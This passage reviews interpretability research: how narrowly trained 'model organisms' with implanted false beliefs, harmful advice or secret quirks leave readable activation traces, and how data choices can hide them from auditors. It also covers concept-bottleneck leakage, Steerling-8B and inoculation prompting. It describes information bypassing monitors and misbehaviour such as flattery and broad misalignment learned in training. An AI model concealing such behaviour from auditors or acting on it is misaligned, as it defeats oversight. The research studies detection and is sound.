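Uniform data can also make a model unusually easy to read, the opposite of what happened with the 100-level games. This matters for *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known odd behaviour so they can test whether a reader finds it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

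| Model organisms | Number | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 20 | Synthetic documents asserting falsehoods, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Harmful advice | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also makes the model misbehave more generally |
| Secret word | 6 | Games in which the model hints at a word without revealing it |
| Liking for cats | 1 | Sequences of numbers that induce the preference without mentioning cats |

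The researchers ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the training. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activation from the organism's and averaged the result separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average of (h_j after training − h_j before training), for positions j = 1 to 5.

They read these differences in two main ways. In the first, called *Patchscope*, they gave the model a prompt with a simple pattern of repeated words and replaced the last activation with a scaled copy of δ_j, which tends to make the model output words related to δ_j. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training topic, depending on the organism and the model. In the second, called steering, they added δ_j to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista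 and a quantum physicist, the steered cat organism offered "a cozy cat coffee".

To measure how much these readings reveal, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained to do. The agent could also question both versions of the model. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. In the table, a grade of at least 2 counts as finding the general topic, and a grade of at least 4 counts as finding details.

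| Agent's information | Questions allowed | Found the topic | Found details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, that the agent was over 30 times better at identifying details, comes from comparing 30% with 1%. A small change in the 1% would change that ratio a lot. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the two figures were 60% and 6%, a tenfold difference. The large absolute gap in both cases supports the main finding that a few tokens of unrelated text are enough to reveal much of an organism's training.

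The trace was still readable in a harder comparison. For ten of the false-belief organisms, the researchers compared the narrowly trained model with the version from before chat training. The difference then also included everything learned in chat training, but the agent did about as well as before. The narrow training dominated the difference even though it was a small part of the total training.

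### Whether the model uses the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them a little better by always leaning towards baking, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

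P keeps only the component of a vector along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. If δ points along the first coordinate and the activation is (1, 4) in the original model and (5, 3) in the organism, the altered activation is (1, 3).

In all three models tested, the replacement made the organism worse at predicting its training documents. Replacing the component along other directions, taken from differences between ordinary activations, had little effect. The replacement made the Qwen and Llama organisms better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. The Gemma organism got slightly worse, but its activations had shifted so much in training that replacing any direction tended to disrupt it.

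The model therefore uses the trace to predict text like its training data. That doesn't show that it needs the trace for the behaviour the researchers wanted to instil, which in these model organisms was believing a false claim. Their later experiments measured the trace and the belief separately.

The researchers kept the 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. They measured belief by averaging three tests: a multiple-choice question, an open question, and a comparison in which the model judged whether the true or false version of events was more plausible. They also tried fewer documents and mixed unrelated conversations into the harmful advice.

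| Change to the data | Readable trace | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text added, Llama 3.2 1B | Fell to baseline with only 4,000 samples | Belief in the false claims became weaker |
| Ordinary text added, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B | Fell steadily as more text was added | Belief weakened much less than in Llama |
| Fewer false documents, Qwen3 1.7B | Became weaker | Belief became weaker |
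| Unrelated chats added to harmful advice | Became weaker, but the agent still did better with it than without | Misbehaviour persisted, with only small changes |

Once ordinary text made up half the mixture, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Qwen, Gemma and the harmful-advice organisms kept most of their trained behaviour despite a large fall in readability. Llama's weaker trace may partly reflect a weaker belief.

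A more direct test measured readability and use separately in the organisms trained with 80,000 ordinary samples. Steering with δ now produced text hardly closer to the training documents than the model's normal replies, but replacing the component along δ still harmed predictions of those documents about half as much as before. The two measurements aren't on comparable scales, so they can't show that readability fell further than use. They do show that the model was still using a direction that the readers could barely interpret.

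Changing the training procedure was less effective than changing the data. The researchers removed the trace's directions from the activations throughout training, but a substantial trace still formed. It became harder for the agent to interpret in only one of three models. Training all the weights instead of a small set of added ones made the trace slightly stronger.

Broader training left much weaker traces. The researchers compared three models before and after their chat training and saw no clear trace of it. Models adapted to a wider subject, such as interpreting biomedical or satellite images, showed a faint trace. This fits the overfitting explanation, since the examples in these datasets had less in common with one another.

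### Equally strong behaviour, different readability

Adding ordinary text changed both the trace and the belief, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the readers' failure. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) held the strength of the behaviour roughly constant and varied how they trained it. They made 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

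*The Model Organism Lottery* tests seven ways of training a quirk into a model. Six of them further train a finished chatbot on example conversations, synthetic documents that convey the quirk indirectly, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated DPO*, repeats the preference training that originally helped turn OLMo into a chatbot, with examples of the quirk included from the start. These examples make up less than 2.5% of the dataset, according to the summary of the paper's first version.

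The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the organisms with a given quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The rates on held-out prompts were within six percentage points of the integrated organism's, except for the OLMo organisms trained on documents about cakes, which showed the quirk slightly less. The organisms rarely showed a quirk where it didn't belong. The researchers left some submarine organisms out of the main results because a language model could guess their quirk from ordinary replies.

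They read the organisms with steering, the logit lens, its variant the Jacobian lens, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Readability varied widely even when the organisms' behaviour was matched. With oracles and steering, the integrated organism was the least readable, or close to it, for every quirk, although the Italian-food version was easy to read with the logit lens. The ranking of the other methods changed between quirks, and often between OLMo and Gemma.

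The researchers then used the organisms as teachers for 96 new models. Each student began as an ordinary chatbot and learned the quirk only from conversations its teacher had written, though some students also trained on unrelated data. The researchers tried to make each student's quirk as strong as its teacher's. The table leaves out students whose teachers had only been instructed to show the quirk.

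| Models | Quirks identified by activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Organisms trained directly, average | 41.1% |
| Organisms trained with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students, average | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preferences | 5.6% |

A student and an organism trained on example conversations learn in much the same way. The main difference is who wrote the text. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that data made to instil a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the organism. A teacher expresses the quirk in its ordinary way of writing, so its students wouldn't inherit that signature. This explanation is untested, but another result also suggests that the source of the data affects readability. When the researchers trained submarine organisms on synthetic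 data instead of examples from existing datasets, the organisms were generally harder to read at the same strength of behaviour, so artificial data doesn't always make a quirk easier to find.

Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences, because shuffling the data for the cake organisms changed their readability far less than switching training methods did. But the readers found the cake quirk hard to detect anyway, which left less room for variation, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the other quirks.

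For the Italian food quirk, oracles given the change in activations from the original model to the finished organism did much better on some organisms than on others. Oracles given only the finished organism did about equally well on all of them. The training method may have affected the overall change in activations more than it affected how the finished model represents the quirk.

### Why the two studies disagree about unrelated data

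Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated data reliably weakened the trace, but Szablewski and colleagues' results were mixed. In their eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, the organisms trained with unrelated data were clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two and about the same in four. Unrelated data lowered the oracles' success by 17.4 points on average for students of teachers trained on conversations, and raised it by 9.8 points for students of teachers trained on documents.

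Part of the disagreement comes from whether the models being compared were matched on behaviour. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false documents fixed but let the strength of the belief vary, so weaker beliefs could explain some of the fall in readability. This applies mostly to Llama, because the belief weakened much less in the other two models.

The method used to read the activations also matters. Minder and colleagues relied on steering and on words read from the activation difference. In the newer study, the steering results were too sparse to be conclusive, and the usable logit-lens results moderately supported the finding that unrelated data lowers readability. Most of the contrary evidence therefore comes from activation oracles, which the earlier study did not use. Unrelated data may weaken the part of the trace that resembles the training topic while leaving other information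 that an oracle can use.

### What a reader's score on model organisms measures

A reader can succeed on a model organism because it is good at finding hidden behaviour or because training left an obvious trace. A developer estimating how often activation oracles would miss a hidden quirk would get about 59 misses in 100 from the directly trained organisms and about 84 from the students. A developer who tested only one kind of organism could not tell which figure applies to a behaviour that arose during normal training.

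A developer learns more from a reader's failure on a narrowly trained organism than from its success. These organisms are often easier to read than those trained in more realistic ways, so a reader that can't find a quirk in them is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. This inference isn't certain, because which organisms are easier to read varies with the quirk and the base model. The newer study also used only harmless quirks and two small base models.

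Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the intended behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each reader on model organisms trained in several ways, including students, and reporting how strongly each organism shows its behaviour. Reporting this matters because benign data can also hide misbehaviour from standard tests without removing it. How realistic an organism needs to be depends on its purpose. One commenter discussing *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 post about side effects in such models, argued that overly obvious quirks are a problem for testing audits but not for studying misalignment.

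The same caution applies to developers who change their data to make a model more readable. In CoinRun, readable features appeared in the networks that performed best on new levels. In the narrowly trained language models, removing the readable trace often improved predictions on ordinary text. Greater readability can therefore accompany either better generalization or overfitting, and testing the model on unfamiliar data helps to tell them apart.

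The chatbot team could check for a trace by training a second copy of its model on the same number of requests, from the same source and in the same style, but none of them harmful. If the probe improved just as much on that copy, the gain would have little to do with learning about harm.

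## Concept labels in training data, and information that goes around them

Readability was a side effect in the experiments on the mix of training examples, but developers can also aim for it directly. They label the training examples with human concepts and train one layer of the model to predict the labels. Each entry of that layer is assigned a named concept from the start, so nobody has to search for a direction that represents the concept after training. The labels change the data, but they affect the model only through the added layer and an added term in the loss. The main difficulty is that an entry can predict its concept well and still carry other information.

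### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the basic design, using arthritis grading from knee X-rays as an example. One network, g, scores the image x on a few concepts, such as "bone spurs". A second network, f, turns those scores into a severity grade. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f receives nothing about the image except the concept scores. A doctor can look at the scores to see what a grade was based on and replace a wrong score with the right one.

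There are three ways to train the two networks.

| Training | What g learns from | What f learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Images and concept labels | True concept labels and grades |
| Sequential | Images and concept labels | The finished g's scores and grades |
| Joint | Concept labels and grades together | g's scores and grades, while g is still changing |

Joint training minimizes a single sum,

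task loss + λ · concept loss,

where λ sets how much accurate concept scores count compared with accurate grades.

For example, suppose bone spurs are the only concept and two patients both have them, but the first has grade 3 arthritis and the second grade 2. If g gives both a score of 1, f has to give both the same grade. The total squared error is then lowest at a grade of 2.5, where it is 0.5. If g gives the second patient 0.9 instead, f can learn to output 3 at a score of 1 and 2 at a score of 0.9. The task loss falls to zero, while the concept loss rises by only 0.1² = 0.01. Both scores still count as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

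The score now carries information about severity, which the name "bone spurs" doesn't mention. Researchers call this *leakage*. A larger λ shrinks the gap between the two scores but doesn't remove the incentive, because a steep enough f can map 1 and 0.99 to different grades. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor changes the 0.9 to its true value of 1, the grade goes from correct to wrong.

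### Experiments on leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the X-ray task. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. Severity can be predicted only roughly from a single symptom, so a model that does much better than this predictor must be getting information from elsewhere. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the predicted grade.

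| Source of the concept values | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so a single number labelled with one symptom carried most of what the model had learned about severity. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only version that works as intended, because f learns from the true concept labels alone and never learns to use extra information in the scores. With all ten concepts, independent training raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44.

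Sequential training can leak badly, even though it looks safe in this table. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested it on the task of telling whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts: whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. They left every 4 and 5 out of the data, so both labels were always "no" and gave no information about the answer. They trained g on these labels alone, then trained f on g's scores. The accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

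A score between 0 and 1 can vary from image to image even when the label is always the same. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the images differ, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. So leakage can happen even when g isn't trained to solve the task, as long as its scores carry some information about the image and f learns to use it.

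Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes much of the extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concept labels are unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and close to 50% with rounded ones. But many yes-or-no concepts together can still describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images with random planes and labelling each image by the side it fell on. One such label predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 55.8% accuracy, and 100 of them reached 78.3%. With g's unrounded scores for the same 100 concepts, accuracy was 92.4%.

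Another possible remedy is to add unnamed entries to the layer, in the hope that they will carry the information the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a task where the model had to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. They gave it concept labels for only two of the numbers. Half the time, those two have the same sign, which determines the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, so the labels alone allow at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Its two named entries predicted their own concepts with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75.

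Adding a third, unnamed entry lowered that figure only to about 0.7, so the named entries still leaked. The unnamed entry's AUROC for the missing concept averaged 0.4 and varied greatly between runs. Mahinpei and colleagues take this as a sign that the entry did not reliably pick up the concept. But an AUROC near 0 would mean that the entry held the concept with its sign reversed, so it may have picked up the concept in some runs.

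Training the entries to be uncorrelated wasn't enough either. In a model trained that way on digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any entry. Two quantities can have zero correlation even when one determines the other. For example, if t is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, then t and t² are uncorrelated, even though t determines t².

### Measuring what leaks

Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy on the task. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognizes male faces partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Newer work therefore tries to measure leakage directly. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the scores ĉ add about the answer y once the yes-or-no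 concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the arthritis example, knowing that a patient has bone spurs leaves two equally likely grades, or one bit of uncertainty. The scores 1 and 0.9 remove it, so the leakage is one bit.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates leakage about the task from leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept carries information about another. Estimating either in practice requires a classifier that can find the extra information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimates are. A low leakage estimate, like a low probe score, may therefore mean only that the classifier missed the extra information.

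Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard training objective rewards each entry for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. They add a loss term that pushes each entry to keep only the information relevant to its concept.

Even an accurate measure of leakage can miss information that bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each, by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the information doesn't pass through them.

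The readable part of a model is therefore informative only if researchers block or measure the information that bypasses it. This matters more in language models, because no list of concepts can cover all the information they need.

### How Guide Labs labelled a trillion tokens

The largest test of concept labels so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it from scratch on text labelled with 33,732 concepts (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next token.

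The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of 150 to 256 tokens, and had a language model write 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone. They grouped the resulting 14 million or so different tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a small annotator model on the results and used it to label about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

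The labels are noisy. When a language model rated how well the annotator's concepts fitted new chunks, the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. The names did better in a study of 34 concepts, in which people saw words typical of each concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names other people wrote. These ratings support the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but they don't test what the trained model stores under each name.

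A label applies to a whole chunk, while the model gives each token its own concept scores. If kₜ is the score for a concept at token t, the training combines the scores as

k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ),

the probability that the concept appears at least once if the tokens are independent. Two tokens with scores of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The loss compares this number with the label, so a single high-scoring token is enough to satisfy it.

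### Named, discovered and left over

Steerling's concept layer comes after the last transformer layer, just before the unembedding. It splits the final activation h into three vectors:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first, k̂, is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each weighted by its score. The second, û, is a similar sum for about 100,000 *discovered* concepts, which had no labels during training. Guide Labs works out what these represent after training, from the words they make more likely (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*). The third, ε, is the remainder, h − k̂ − û.

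Since ε is whatever the concepts miss, the named part, the discovered part and ε always add up to the original activation when the finished model runs. The layer therefore doesn't block any information, so it isn't a bottleneck in the original sense. Training has to make ε small. One loss term fits the named scores to the labels, and another trains the discovered part to match what the named part leaves out. The team also randomly dropped part of ε during training to discourage the model from depending on it.

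*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version that had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through named or discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the remainder, and kept it because removing it reduced capability too much. On seven benchmarks, the finished base model averaged 51.6, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, each averaged between 48.2 and 67.3.

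The unembedding is linear, so a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities is exactly the sum of a named, a discovered and a leftover contribution. Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share as

(|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |leftover|),

averaged over predictions on held-out text.

| Stage | Share from concepts | Share from the remainder | Dependence between named and discovered parts |
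|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.907 |
| After mid-training | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.546 |
| After instruction tuning | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.863 |

The share from concepts counts named and discovered concepts together. If the remainder contributes 1, the share is 87.5% whether named concepts contribute 6 and discovered ones 1, or the reverse. The figures therefore can't show how much of a prediction goes through concepts that were named before training.

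The formula also ignores signs. Suppose the named concepts contribute 4, the discovered ones −3 and the remainder 1. The concepts' share is again 87.5%, but the token's total score is 2, and half of that comes from the remainder.

### What the remainder could contain

The best evidence that the remainder matters little comes from Guide Labs' model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), which reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This need not conflict with the decision to keep ε, which was based on training models without the remainder. Benchmarks with a few fixed answers may also miss small changes in a token's score that would alter free-form text. And a remainder that contributes little on average can still determine the output in rare cases, which are often the ones a safety monitor has to catch.

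The table's last column shows how strongly the named and discovered parts vary together, and lower is better. This dependence fell during mid-training, then rose above its earlier level with instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a question and its answer can involve different concepts. The measure is a covariance, so it detects only linear dependence. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the right test because the parts add up linearly in the output.

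The measure can miss a relationship like the one between t and t². Suppose a named concept has a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and a discovered concept is active at 0 and 1 but not at 0.5. Their covariance is zero, yet the discovered concept's contribution to the output still depends on the named concept's score. An operator who sets the named score to zero would leave that contribution in place. Ismail and colleagues also probed their earlier model and found that concepts were easier to detect in the concept layer's representations than in what they call the residual, but the residual may still contain them.

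The named scores could leak as well. To prevent this, the team replaced them with the true labels during pretraining, at first always and later at random half the time. This is a partial version of independent training. But during mid-training they reduced the replacement rate to zero so that the model would learn to work with its own scores, as it must in use. From then on, the named scores and the output were trained jointly, as in the X-ray models where leakage occurred.

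None of the paper's four interpretability metrics tests for this kind of leakage. Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects its named concepts with an AUROC of 96.2%, but the leaking entries in Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number task scored slightly higher on their own concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would correctly predict the effect of editing the score, but the name would describe only part of what the score contains.

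A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, goes further and objects that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The architecture rules out the strongest version of this objection, because a named score feeds directly into the output, and changing the score changes the output by a known amount. But most of the computation that chooses a token happens in the layers below, before the model computes h, and the concept layer describes only the result.

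Steering gives some evidence that the concepts' names match their effects on the text. The team steered the model with a concept's direction and had a language model rate how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. After pretraining, the average rating was 1.07 with steering, 0.03 without it, and 0.91 when the prompt asked for the concept instead. But steering made the writing worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active in the layer at any steering strength. The team then trained the model to respond to steering, and the rating rose to 1.25 by the end of mid-training. Because of that training, the later rating is weaker evidence about whether the model had already been using the concepts.

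### Closing the other paths

Changes to the architecture can have the same problem as labels. In a 2022 study of *softmax linear units*, or SoLU, Anthropic researchers replaced the function that each neuron in a layer applies to its input. The new function multiplies each value by its softmax weight, so large values suppress small ones. For example, inputs of 4 and 1 become about 3.81 and 0.05. More neurons then responded to something a person could describe. But some features appeared to remain as patterns of very small values, which a later normalization step scaled back up, so looking only at the strongly active neurons would miss them.

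Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) closed such paths during training in *INTERPBENCH*. They wanted small transformers that implement a known algorithm, so that researchers can check whether their tools find it. They started from *interchange intervention training*, which uses activation patching as a training signal. Researchers write the algorithm as a series of steps and assign each step to a part of the network, such as an attention head. They then replace the activations of the assigned parts with those from another input, and penalize any difference between the network's output and what the algorithm would output after the same swap.

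This method never tests the unassigned parts, which can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and the network's output is the sum of three parts. The assigned part A computes 3x + 2, and the unassigned parts B and C compute x and −x. For x = 2, the output is 8 + 2 − 2 = 8, which is correct. Copying A from a run with x = 5 gives 17 + 2 − 2 = 17, which matches the algorithm's output for x = 5. But copying only B from that run gives 8 + 5 − 2 = 11, so B affects the output although it has no role in the algorithm.

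Gupta and colleagues therefore added a *strictness loss*, which swaps the unassigned parts too and penalizes any change from the correct answer. They trained 16 main models until, on held-out inputs, swapping assigned parts always matched the algorithm and swapping unassigned parts never changed the answer. Without the strictness loss, some unassigned parts had much larger effects than they should have.

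The guarantee holds only for inputs from the task, and an unassigned part may still add a constant amount to the output. Each model performs only one simple task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The method also requires researchers to know the complete algorithm in advance, and they don't know it for ordinary language.

Developers could still use such swaps to measure how much a path they can't close affects a model's output. For Steerling, they could replace ε with the remainder from an unrelated text and count how often the model's next choice of token changes, especially on harmful requests. But training the model until the swaps changed nothing would make the remainder useless, which amounts to removing it. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because their models needed it.

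## Filtering and reframing data with the help of an interpretability tool

Guide Labs had to choose Steerling's concepts and design a layer for them before training began. A developer who wants to keep an ordinary architecture can instead use an interpretability tool to inspect the training data and then change it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes a pipeline that does this for preference data. Before training, the developer runs the chosen and rejected answers through the model, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and decides which of those concepts the model should learn.

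### Predicting what a dataset will teach

The researchers tested the pipeline mainly on Dolci, the open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. Ai2, which develops OLMo, publishes the individual pairs and the model's intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can compare a prediction made from the data with what a model learns from it.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's demonstration answers and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 entries on its activations. A single entry is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped entries that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. For each preference pair, an entry scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of tokens in only the chosen answer, −1 if in only the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average over its entries. For example, if two of a cluster's four entries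 pass the 1% threshold only in the chosen answer, a third passes it in both answers and the fourth in neither, the cluster's score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

The pipeline also sorts the pairs into 512 groups by content and checks whether a concept is more strongly associated with the chosen answer inside a group than outside it. This comparison matters because chosen answers may simply be longer, which would activate more entries of every kind. The sorting ignores which answer was chosen, because using that information would build the difference into the groups. A result counts only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

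A second version groups the pairs by the concepts in their prompts. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). The prompt-based version reached an R² of 0.58. Many of its groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

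The R² of 0.9 covers only changes that the autoencoder can represent. The same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements of the outcome, so a behaviour it has no features for would be missing from both and wouldn't lower the R².

Within that limit, the pipeline found problems that few people would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's account of the same work, describes pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a dangerous request because the request is framed as fiction, while the rejected answer refuses. The model complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. In another group of pairs, the chosen answers are vivid stories about characters who kill the fish in a pond by passing gas in it.

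### Splitting a reward into concepts

Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, *Anatomy of Post-Training* offers four ways to keep the model from learning it. All four follow from the same piece of mathematics. Preference training tries to raise a reward r(x, y) for answers y to prompts x without moving the model far from its starting point π₀. It looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

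where the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the cost of moving. For a single prompt, this expression equals

−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore

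π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor, exp(r/β), that grows with the answer's reward r. If the reward is a sum of terms log cᵢ(x, y), where cᵢ is a classifier's score for concept i, this factor is a product of the scores, each raised to the power 1/β. Each concept therefore multiplies the probability separately. To stop the model from learning an unwanted concept, a developer has to cancel that concept's factor.

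For example, suppose β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer, with or without flattery. The reward contributes a factor of 0.8 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. It also accidentally contributes a factor of 0.75 for flattering answers and 0.25 for plain ones.

| Answer | Before training | Combined factor | After training | After training, flattery factor cancelled |
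|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, flattering | 25% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
| Right, plain | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong, flattering | 25% | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 15% | 10% |
| Wrong, plain | 25% | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 5% | 10% |

Ordinary training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 80% and the share of flattering answers from 50% to 75%. With the flattery factor cancelled, 80% of answers are still correct, but only 50% are flattering.

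This result assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. In the example, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be flattering at the start. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones were flattering, rewarding correctness alone would raise flattery from 50% to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Cancelling the flattery factor would not prevent this increase.

### Four ways to cancel a factor

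*Reward shaping* subtracts λ log c from the reward, where c is the reader's score for the unwanted concept. Setting λ = 1 cancels the factor exactly, and a larger λ more than cancels it. In the example, λ = 2 would reduce flattery to 25%, below where it started.

*Filtering* removes the examples or tokens in which the concept predicts which answer was chosen, so the concept's factor never enters the reward. Filtering can stop flattery from rising above 50%, but it can't push flattery below that.

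Inoculation prompting and steering leave the reward alone. Their temporary instruction or added direction makes the starting model more likely to show the concept during training. For DPO, the paper writes the loss on a pair as

−log σ(βΔ + λA),

where σ is the logistic function. Δ is how much more training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, and A is how much more the instruction or direction favours it. Training pushes on a pair in proportion to 1 − σ(βΔ + λA). At the start Δ is zero, so the push is 0.5 if A is also zero, but only 0.12 if λA = 2. The model has less reason to change because the instruction already explains much of the preference. If neither answer shows the concept, A is close to zero and the push stays the same.

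### How inoculation prompting works

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also answered unrelated prompts in capitalised Spanish. In another run, the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left it out when testing, and the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced Spanish without capitals.

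Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. In the flattery example, 75% of the training answers flatter but the model flatters only 50% of the time, so training has to make flattery 1.5 times as likely. If an instruction already makes the model flatter 75% of the time, it has nothing left to learn about flattery, though it still has to raise its share of right answers from 50% to 80%. When the instruction is removed after training, the model should go back to flattering 50% of the time. This assumes that the instruction affects only flattery and that what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

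The wording experiments support this explanation. Models that learn to write insecure code often misbehave in unrelated conversations too. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented this. A prompt describing subtle errors in the code was also effective, but a similar one that said only that the model writes code was not. In another experiment, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to associate the name Alice with capitals and the name Bob with Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

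The separation isn't always clean. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, though it did not have this effect on Qwen. Some prompts can still bring out the wider misbehaviour in an inoculated model.

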